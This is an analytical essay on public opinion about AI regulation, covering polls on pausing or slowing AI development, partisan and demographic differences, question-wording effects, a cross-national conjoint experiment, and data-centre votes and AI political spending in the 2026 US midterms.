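The Future of Life Institute found 64% in favour of an immediate pause, more than twice the 30% Quinnipiac found a year later. The most likely explanation is that the polls offered different options. Quinnipiac let people choose a slowdown, and nearly half did. People who can only accept or reject a pause may accept it because they have no other way to say that development should be slower. The institute also found 73% support for "slow, heavily regulated" development, which suggests that many people who accepted a pause would have been content with less. Its 64% is better read as the share who would accept a pause than as the share who would choose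 one over a slowdown.

The conditions for ending the halt also differ. Quinnipiac's option was to stop until the safety of powerful systems "can be evaluated", while the institute's pause would last until advanced AI is "proven to be safe". Evaluation might take months, but researchers have no agreed way to prove that a highly capable system is safe, so the institute's pause could last indefinitely. Neither result shows how long people would tolerate a pause.

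Public support for stopping AI development rises somewhat with the AI's capability. The institute asked respondents about AI that matches human experts and AI that surpasses people. For expert-level AI, 17% said that nobody should ever develop it, and another 40% wanted a halt until developers could show it was safe and controllable. Together these groups made up 57% of respondents, compared with 64% for superhuman AI. Only 5% wanted either kind as quickly as possible. Nearly half of respondents (49%) expected expert-level AI within two years.

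Majorities favored slowing AI development in polls from both 2023 and 2026. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, lists an August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 72% of voters preferred slowing development, and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that it needed to slow. The questions and populations differ, so the six-point difference isn't evidence that support fell.

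### Differences by party, age, gender and use of AI

Democrats are the keenest on regulation and slowing down, but most Republicans agree with them.

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government does too little on AI (USC) | 86% | 72% | 68% |
| Government has done too little on AI (Annenberg, summer) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Want more regulation (Navigator) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
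| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | – | 54% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, June) | 71% | 59% | 66% |

The gap between the parties ranges from 5 to 22 points. One possible reason is that answers about whether the government is doing enough partly reflect people's views of the administration. Donald Trump, a Republican, was president in 2026, so some Republicans may have hesitated to criticise the government, while some Democrats may have been eager to. Navigator's question doesn't mention the government, and its 13-point gap is smaller than USC's 18 or Annenberg's 22.

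That can't explain the 22-point gap in the AP-NORC poll, which asked only about the pace of AI. Trump has opposed a slowdown, and Republican voters may have followed, which would fit YouGov's much smaller gap in June. But these are single polls by different firms, and some of the difference could easily be chance.

In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. A treaty is therefore the measure in these polls most likely to become a partisan issue.

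Views differ less consistently by age. USC found a small gap, with 74% of Gen Z and Millennials and 79% of older people saying that the government did too little on AI. In Annenberg's summer round, the share who said this was highest among people under 30, at 74%, and lowest among those aged 30 to 49, at 64%. It was 67% among those aged 50 to 64 and 70% among those over 65. USC combined people in their twenties with people in their early forties, which may have hidden a real difference between them. But Annenberg's youngest group had only 213 people, and its margin of error is about ±9 points with the survey's weighting.

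*How Americans' opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Annenberg similarly found that 47% of people under 30 expected a negative effect on the country, against 30% of those over 65. Polls disagree about which age group is more concerned about the pace of development, so they don't establish whether younger or older people are more likely to support a slowdown. In the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 were more concerned about the pace than those over 60. But in Fox News's early 2026 poll, people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was developing too fast, and in YouGov's June poll, 28% of adults under 45 found the pace about right, against 18% of older people.

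The gender gap is clearer. Women told Navigator Research that they were more anxious than hopeful about AI by 45% to 21%, while men were evenly split, 34% to 35%. The gap was wider among parents, with mothers more anxious by 46% to 21% and fathers more hopeful by 37% to 29%. Fox News also found that women were more likely than men to think AI was moving too fast. These differences in mood and in views of AI's pace may not carry over fully to support for a particular law.

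Most frequent users of AI want more regulation of it. In USC's survey, 73% of daily users said the government did too little to regulate AI, compared with 76% of people who never use it. The share was highest, at 84%, among people who use it less than monthly. In Annenberg's survey, 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users said the government did too little. Navigator found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology.

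Heavy users aren't uniformly enthusiastic about AI, which helps explain this. In Annenberg's summer round, 29% of them expected AI to be good for the country and the same share expected it to be bad. Among non-users, 9% expected a good effect and 54% a bad one. Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to remove worry either. In the full report by the Future of Life Institute (2025), people who scored high on judging what current AI can do were more likely than others to see its risks as good reasons not to develop it.

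*The Closing Window* argues that restraint gets harder as people come to depend on AI. If dependence already produced strong opposition to restraint, daily users should show it, and so far their answers differ from other people's by at most about eight points. But comparing different people at one time can't show how the same people's views change as they rely on AI more. Users also weren't told that a rule might take away something they use.

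### Whom people trust to make the rules

Americans want more rules for AI but don't much trust the people who would write them, and they trust AI companies least. Quinnipiac found that 45% have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% don't have much, and only 3% have a lot. In USC's survey, 71% didn't trust big technology companies at all to do what was best for society when developing data centres. Trust is also low in businesses that use AI, a much broader group than AI developers. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. The fall was steepest among adults under 30.

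Trust in the government isn't much higher. USC found that 59% had no trust at all in the national government on data centres. In Fox News's early 2026 poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a figure that has hardly changed since 2023. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were one of the few groups in which a majority (57%) was confident, which suggests that trust depends partly on who is in office.

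Neither party has gained broad public trust on AI. According to Labow, 23% trust Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trust Republicans more, and 39% say neither can do a good job. Trump's handling of AI had 31% approval. A party that earned the public's trust on AI could gain votes, provided voters care enough about the issue.

Many people trust independent experts to regulate AI. When Navigator let people pick up to three bodies that they most trusted to do this, 48% chose independent experts outside government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency, 21% AI companies and 21% an international organisation. Another 17% trusted none of those listed. This fits the strong support for independent safety standards, which would give neither companies nor politicians the final say over whether a model is safe.

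Wording again changes the ranking. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) describes a Harris survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. That is more than double the share who picked a new federal agency from Navigator's list. Harris asked about an agency alone and called it bipartisan, while Navigator offered it as one choice alongside independent experts. Many people evidently find an agency acceptable even if it isn't their first choice. International bodies also rank higher when described differently. Navigator's example was one run by the United Nations, but when the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide the direction of advanced AI, "international scientific organizations" came first, narrowly ahead of national government agencies.

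Most people who want the federal government to lead on AI regulation apparently don't want it to stop states from acting before Congress passes rules of its own. In Annenberg's spring round, 52% wanted the federal government to lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% weren't sure. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, and even among Republicans the figure was 20%. Half of voters accepted state rules as a stopgap before federal legislation, and a further 20% wanted the states to keep this power permanently.

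## Does that support survive costs, rival aims and counter-arguments?

Few of the poll questions that produced these majorities included the drawbacks a safety measure might have for respondents. Support could shrink once opponents point out those drawbacks, especially among people who had barely thought about the issue before the poll.

### Why agreement can be shallow

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with most statements, probably inflated the 86% support for an off switch. Some of the people who supported one might also have agreed that an off switch is unnecessary. A pollster can estimate how many by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement.

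Other people answer questions they have never considered. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some policy questions, many people switched sides from one interview to the next with no apparent pattern. Converse concluded that they had no real opinion and were answering more or less at random. The overall percentages hardly moved because the switches cancelled out. A steady national figure therefore doesn't mean that individuals have made up their minds.

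John Zaller gave a less bleak explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Most people hold conflicting thoughts about an issue, and their answer depends on which ones come to mind when they are asked. Someone may fear AI-made weapons and also dislike government red tape. This person will probably answer a question that mentions bioweapons differently from one that mentions bureaucracy, and both answers are sincere. On Zaller's account, a campaign against an AI law could reduce support without changing anyone's values, by getting people to think about red tape more often.

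Weak opinions are especially likely on a subject as new as AI. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that many surveys assume people are familiar with AI instead of checking. About 88% of the survey questions they examined were about what people know or believe. Only 7% were about behaviour, which would be a better sign of how much an opinion matters to someone.

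### What happens when people have to choose

A forced-choice question makes people pick between stated alternatives, so they can't simply agree. The AI Policy Institute relied heavily on such questions in its June 2026 survey. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording, so readers can see what each majority was choosing between. The remaining respondents in each row weren't sure.

| Format | Measure | Support | Opposition or alternative |
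|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | A guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% |
| Agree or disagree | No AI smarter than humans until companies show they can control it | 82% | 8% |
| Forced choice, no arguments | Mandatory guardrails rather than no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Forced choice, no arguments | Mandatory guardrails rather than a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Forced choice, no arguments | Required rather than voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
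| Forced choice after both sides' arguments | Formal safety review rather than light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Forced choice after both sides' arguments | Government-led rather than company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose after both sides' arguments | A law making companies test powerful models before release | 71% | 13% |
| Support or oppose after both sides' arguments | Government testing of models before release | 59% | 23% |
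| Support or oppose after both sides' arguments | Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% |

The AI Policy Institute says it paired each option "against its strongest objection", but the question behind the 78% result didn't do this. Under the "no regulation" option, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under the guardrails option, companies would have to stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and stop the AI from evading human control. Voters therefore read about two frightening dangers that guardrails would address, but nothing about slower innovation, higher prices or competition with China. The institute's main chart shows six choices that the regulated option won, and only the one on government-led standards included an argument for each side.

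When voters read both sides' arguments, between 55% and 71% supported the safety measure, compared with 82% to 86% for the agree-or-disagree statements. The arguments may have caused part of that difference, but the questions also covered different measures. An off switch might be more popular than an international standard however the question is worded. A clean test would ask random halves of a sample about the same measure and include the objection for only one half.

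Small changes in a measure also affect support. A law requiring companies to test their own models had 71% support, while one requiring testing by government experts had 59%, although the objections to both were slower AI development and too much government power. Support for company testing was 72% among both Democrats and Republicans, but support for government testing was 56% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. Democrats may have been reluctant to give the Trump administration a bigger role, even in a policy they would otherwise like.

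Support depended most on the alternative offered. The institute asked voters about a ban on building more powerful AI until research proved it safe. The ban was chosen by 63% of voters when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21% when the alternative was guardrails, although its wording was almost identical. At most about one in five voters therefore preferred a ban to both alternatives, and most of its apparent supporters chose it to reject an unregulated industry. Support for the ban on local data centres fell in the same way, but by less.

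The institute says it used split-sample experiments, in which random groups get different versions of a question, but its published results don't show which questions were tested this way. If the same voters answered both versions of the ban question, seeing one could have affected their answer to the other.

Forced-choice questions also hide mixed feelings. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought they were equal. Without that middle option, the question would have made many of the 43% pick a side. The AI Policy Institute let people answer "not sure", but being unsure isn't the same as wanting something between the two policies.

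The sponsor's aims also matter. In *New Polling*, a January 2026 release, the AI Policy Institute said that voters "want lawmakers to act". In an earlier poll, reported by TIME, it asked voters to choose between a "careful controlled approach" to AI that would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and an unconstrained race with China. Three-quarters of voters in both parties chose the careful approach, but its description included a national security benefit.

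The institute has some evidence that its panel is sound. In 2023 it had YouGov repeat a set of its questions, and the results were close. However, YouGov used the same wording, so the check could reveal a problem with the sample but not with the questions.

### How a conjoint experiment works

In a forced choice between two long descriptions, it is hard to tell which part of a description won people over. A conjoint experiment gets round this by varying the parts at random. Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, the political scientists who wrote *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It worked like this:

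1. The respondent reads a short passage about AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, which mentions both benefits and risks.
2. A computer creates two proposals for regulating AI in that area. It randomly sets each proposal's aim (people's safety or technological innovation), who would develop the rules (government authorities or technology firms) and the level (national or international).
3. The respondent picks one of the two proposals, then rates each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).
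4. The respondent judges three pairs in each of the three areas, or nine pairs in total.
5. The researchers combine everyone's choices, which here covered 256,302 proposals.

The computer sets the features at random, so safety proposals are no more likely than innovation proposals to involve governments or international rules. If people choose safety proposals more often, the aim must be the reason.

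The usual way to report the result is a marginal mean, which is the share of all proposals with a given feature that respondents chose:

marginal mean of safety = safety proposals chosen / safety proposals shown

If respondents saw 1,000 safety proposals and chose 560 of them, the marginal mean would be 0.56. Respondents always choose one proposal from each pair, so the average across all proposals is 0.50. A feature that doesn't affect their choices also has a marginal mean of 0.50.

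Lundgren and Tallberg found a marginal mean of about 0.56 for safety and 0.44 for innovation, a gap of roughly 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about 3 points each. The choice between safety and innovation therefore mattered about four times as much as who regulates or at what level.

It would be easy to misread 0.56 as meaning that 56% of people prefer safety. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so respondents couldn't use it to choose between them. Those pairs always contribute one chosen and one rejected proposal, which pulls the marginal mean towards 0.50. The share of choices that safety won when the aims differed, s, follows from:

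0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × s = 0.563

This gives an s of about 0.61, meaning that people chose safety about 61% of the time when one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than the 78% to 8% that the AI Policy Institute found for guardrails over no regulation.

Some of these choices were also fairly casual. Respondents picked the first proposal 56% of the time, so position had about half as much influence as a safety aim. This order effect doesn't bias the main result, since safety proposals were equally likely to come first or second. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and those who passed had slightly stronger preferences.

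The ratings suggest people didn't feel strongly about the choice. A safety aim raised a proposal's rating by only about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, and even proposals with less popular features were rated above the midpoint on average. Many people who picked the safety proposal would probably have accepted the other one. But every proposal was a form of regulation, so the choices don't show how many people would have preferred no regulation.

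### Differences between countries and social groups

The averages hide large differences between countries. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen. A negative number means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
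|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Chinese respondents had no significant preference for safety, and Indian respondents' preference for it fell just short of significance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there put more weight on economic growth from technology. Respondents in the two leading AI powers did not prefer international rules. Chinese respondents favoured national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

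The American result helps explain why polls on international cooperation disagree. The AI Policy Institute found 55% support for shared safety standards, but its poll didn't offer national standards as an alternative. In the conjoint experiment, where the alternative was national regulation, the international version had no advantage. When Fox News asked voters to choose between international cooperation and acting independently, they split almost evenly. Many Americans may therefore accept international standards without preferring them to a national law.

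Preferences also vary with the kind of AI. International rules gained about 5 points for AI in warfare, but only about 2 for AI in the workplace and in policing. For workplace AI, people had no clear preference between government authorities and technology firms. A treaty on military AI may therefore have better prospects than a general one.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite respondents' preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. If affluent people have more influence on policy, as Gilens and Page argue, laws could favor safety less than the public does.

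But part of this gap may reflect differences between countries rather than classes. About 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes by their own country's standards, compared with about 13% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. The elite group therefore probably included many people from the two countries where the preference for safety was weakest. The Chinese sample also had the strongest preference for government regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg treat the comparison as exploratory because they didn't include it in the plan they registered before the study.

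The samples are another limitation. The survey company recruited people through online panels and set quotas for age, gender and education. In India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, it found so few people with little education that some of their answers received more than 16 times the average weight. Without the weights, the preference for safety was also statistically significant in China and India, though it was still weaker there than in the other five countries.

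The design also reduces AI regulation to three features, none of which is a price. Choosing safety meant passing over a proposal to promote innovation, but participants didn't learn how much innovation they might lose. Even if people vote the way they choose in such experiments, these results can't show how they would react to a specific price or loss of innovation.

A conjoint experiment could measure whether support survives costs by adding a cost to the proposals. Suppose proposals also varied in how much they raised the monthly price of AI services, and each extra $10 reduced a proposal's chance of being chosen by 5 percentage points. A safety aim that added 12.5 points would then offset a price rise of about $25 a month. Researchers could do the same with months of delay to a new medicine.

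### Slower innovation and competition with China

When polls do include a drawback of AI rules, it is usually slower innovation. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that, in March 2025, 62% of US voters wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair "even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules, even if that increased the risks. Each option had a drawback, which makes this a fairer choice than one between guardrails and no regulation. Support for rules was 16 points lower than the 78% in the AI Policy Institute's poll, though the two polls were more than a year apart and offered different policies.

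Support can be high even when a poll question mentions slower development. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards, but the question offered no rival option. People may also take slower development to mean a slightly less impressive chatbot next year, which is easy to accept.

Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but even with this trade-off, more of them favoured regulation than opposed it.

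Voters care about keeping the U.S. lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* draws on a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people. Most voters in Change Research's March 2025 poll also wanted the United States to maintain its lead and slow China's progress. In these results, then, people favor safety over an aim they also hold, which is better evidence of firm support than if they didn't care about the lead.

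The result may depend on how closely a poll ties regulation to a Chinese victory. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that a plurality of Americans thought Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. It concluded that this threat can soften support for restrictions, though only a minority favored rapid development. A campaign against regulation would present losing the lead as certain, not just possible as in Swartz's question.

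Fear of China can also increase support for some safety measures. When the AI Policy Institute asked about priorities for AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Among Republicans, 72% supported export controls on AI and 71% supported cybersecurity requirements for developers. A testing law presented as a way to keep dangerous models from America's enemies could appeal to voters who would reject a slowdown for fear of falling behind.

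People may not notice that two of their aims conflict, though. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* similarly argued, based on an early survey experiment, that warnings about an arms race with China need to explain the policy trade-offs.

### Hearing the other side

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which briefs people on a policy before asking for their view, ran the fullest test of opposing arguments. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults who read arguments for and against several proposals. Experts from each side had reviewed the material. One group of proposals covered AI that makes important decisions about people, for example in hiring, banking and health care.

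Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against regulating these systems convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found each argument for regulation convincing. Even the lowest figures for each side imply that at least 36% found arguments on both sides convincing (59 + 77 − 100), as Zaller's account would predict.

After reading both sides, 79% still wanted these programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them, compared with 81% after a similar briefing in 2024. Support for audits of programs already in use was 78%, and 74% wanted companies to disclose training information when the government asked for it. Support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons was also 74%, down from 81% in 2024.

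These figures are high for people who had just read objections that most of them found convincing. But the program reports support only after the briefing, so it is unclear how much the objections reduced it. Respondents also read the arguments in favour, which may have offset any loss of support. The test they supported would check systems that make decisions about people for bias, legal violations and security flaws. Support could be lower for testing general-purpose models for more remote dangers.

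Messages can also reduce support for regulation without mentioning its drawbacks. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans, using messages that described AI's environmental effects as either positive or negative. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of government subsidies to help people adopt AI. Companies may therefore be able to weaken support for a safety law without attacking it, by getting people to think about how AI could help the climate.

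Messages in favour of AI don't always persuade people, though. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which American voters read unattributed quotations about AI. The speakers were Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Voters agreed most with the pope, then with Hawley, a Republican critic of the industry. Removing the names kept people from siding with a speaker just because they liked him, but in a real campaign they would know who was speaking.

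The objections in these surveys were mostly about innovation, red tape, government power and China. None of the questions described a safety rule that would raise people's own bills or delay a treatment they might need. Americans have hopes for AI in medical research, so a warning about delayed cures could reduce support much more than one about slower innovation.

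## Does concern about AI turn into votes and political pressure?

Answering a poll takes almost no effort, while voters have to weigh all their concerns at once. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are therefore a better test of how much AI matters to people than most surveys. Dozens of towns and counties voted directly on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and candidates across the country took positions on these centres. Voters opposed data centres in almost all of the direct votes, but far fewer people seem to have chosen a candidate because of AI.

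### The local votes on data centres

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported their construction. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted slightly more broadly and found that 46 of 47 measures in ten states went against data centres.

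Most of the results weren't close. The restrictive side won 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the council's decision to rezone land for a developer's project, even though the deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

These places aren't a random sample of the country. Wilmington voted because residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote, and people who are happy with their local data centre have little reason to do that. Recent midterms have drawn more than 100 million voters, so 260,000 votes is about a quarter of 1% of midterm turnout. That total also counts many Wilmington voters four times, because they voted on four measures.

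However, national surveys also show opposition to data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, reports an August poll in which 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52% of Republicans.

Most voters who had a say on data centres in November voted against them, but earlier polls had been mixed. In May, Napolitan News (2026) briefly explained what a data centre does and then found 49% in favour of one in their community and 40% against. A Gallup poll reported the same month found seven in ten opposed. A campaign could have misread the first poll as proof that a little information would win people over.

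Ballot wording also made some difference. In Lundry's count, the restrictive side averaged 76% when the measure used the words "data center" and 64% when it didn't. Nearly half of that gap comes from Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Without Harwood, the 64% rises to about 69%. Many people also want independent review of AI models, so supporters of testing laws might find the Harwood result discouraging, but one vote by 430 people in a small town is weak evidence.

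Blanket bans did at least as well as temporary pauses, averaging 78% compared with 74%. In national polls, by contrast, people prefer slowing AI development to stopping it. But all seven pauses were in Maine, so the similar averages may reflect differences between places.

### How 56% and 1% can both be right

The headline "56% Cite AI in Vote" in EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026) presents an answer about AI data centres as one about AI. EPIC is a privacy group, and its post about a news article doesn't name the poll, but the figure comes from NBC News's exit polls. According to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), a majority of voters in those polls called AI data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

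Mills also reports a very different number, from the Republican polling firm Cygnal. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI ranked last among the options for what drove people's votes, at 1%. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) gives the national issue ranking on election day. The table summarizes each question.

| Poll | What voters answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll, 3 November | How much of a factor AI data centres were in their vote | 56% crucial or major |
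| NBC News poll, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% AI |
| AP Voter Poll, 3 November | Most important issue facing the country | About 40% the economy, about 30% the state of democracy |

Voters in the exit poll could call data centres a major factor and say the same about prices, health care and the war in Iran. Suppose that 95 out of 100 voters call prices a major factor, 70 say so of health care and 56 of data centres. If the same voters were then asked for their single most important issue, 60 could choose prices, 37 health care and 3 data centres without anyone lying or changing their mind.

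AI isn't the top issue even when people don't have to choose just one. The economy, health care and the Iran war lead Gallup's late-October ranking in Saad (2026), *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues, which suggests that people rated each issue separately. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) also puts the economy first, and reports that clear majorities in both parties called the future of democracy very important to their vote. It is therefore ordinary for a majority to call an issue important when asked this kind of question. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue.

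Reason argues that the low figures understate anger about data centres, because people who fear higher electricity prices may tell a pollster that their top issue is the cost of living. Lundry similarly concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of the problem voters could see.

That is plausible, but prices are only part of the objection. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that people's support for a nearby data centre depended most on how they thought it would affect local quality of life. Asked for reasons in their own words, 28% of respondents to the August survey mentioned environmental damage and 15% mentioned quality of life.

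A small group of single-issue voters can still matter. If 3% of voters choose a candidate based only on data centres, and four in five of them back the candidate who opposes data centres, that candidate gains 2.4 points and the opponent 0.6. That 1.8-point difference could decide a close race, but only if these voters would otherwise have split evenly. None of the polls asked how people would have voted if data centres hadn't been an issue.

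### Did data centres cost anyone a seat?

In some midterm races, voters seem to have punished candidates for supporting the AI industry. In South Carolina, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, whose ads called Graham "Data Center Darline". Democrats whose platforms included hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

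Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. That needs to be compared with the share of boosters among Republicans who kept similar seats. If that share was also about 87%, being a booster made no difference. On data centres specifically, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, so any election that went badly for Republicans would have removed many data centre supporters.

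Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses as reasons for the election to go badly for the president's party. Still, Garofalo thinks few people predicted the scale of the Democratic victory.

Comparing Democrats with each other removes some of this problem, and gives less support to the data centre theory. Reason reports an analysis in which Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try the message. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres before election day, but only Shapiro won.

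The most useful evidence is probably the CBS News finding that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still predominantly voted Republican. They may have been angry enough to vote against the data centre, but most didn't see it as a reason to change parties.

We also can't infer which party people trust on AI from their views on data centres. In a September poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). In a Hart Research poll two months later, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*). The climate campaign group that released the second poll has an interest in that result, but voters may well see the two issues differently.

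### What the AI money bought

Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Super PACs are political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Two networks got most of the attention. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First favors stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has a Democratic arm and a Republican arm.

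Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future, the industry's fund, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Public First, the safety fund, spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who came second. Neither side can claim much from the result, because Public First's candidate lost despite its higher spending, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

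In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Favourites in safe seats usually win without help, so a fund can build an impressive winning record by backing them. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Graham in South Carolina. The network launched with about $100 million and ended the cycle with just over $20 million.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans backed by the pro-safety network did badly too. Most Republicans supported by either network lost, in a year when voters turned against their party. The funds also chose their races for strategic reasons, and their opponents reacted, so the results can't isolate the effect of the money as well as an experiment that assigned it at random to similar races.

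Political spending may discourage AI legislation even when it fails to win races. A state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might hesitate to sponsor the next AI law, and vote counts wouldn't show that effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, but a donor would consider the bills that legislators drop as well as the seats won.

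### Does anger at data centres help rules on advanced AI?

Optimists think that data centres give people something to vote against and that politicians will respond with broader AI rules. The researchers in Talking Points Memo argue that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on the new Congress's agenda. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, even though few had voted because of AI.

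Wider worries about AI may also contribute to the anger. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the webinar Mills covers that voters felt the world was slipping out of their control and weren't angry about any one thing. In Cygnal's focus groups, some people wondered whether data centres would expand surveillance. Opposition to data centres could also slow AI development more directly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) warned in August that losses for supporters of data centres might encourage more construction pauses and threaten investment in AI.

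On the pessimistic view, opposition to data centres won't turn into pressure for AI safety measures. Many neighbours might drop their objections if a developer paid for its own power supply, used less water and built further from houses, even if no AI model had been tested. A town's ban can also move the data centre to the next town. And the public isn't demanding a national regulator for advanced AI. In the Napolitan News poll, only 25% of voters wanted the federal government to decide on rules and licences for data centres, while 67% preferred state or local government.

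Combining AI safety with opposition to data centres also carries a political risk. Newsweek found that Republican and Democratic lawmakers held similar positions on AI safety on average, and that data centres were the one area where party predicted a lawmaker's view. A testing law promoted as part of a campaign against data centres could lose Republican legislators who might otherwise have supported it.

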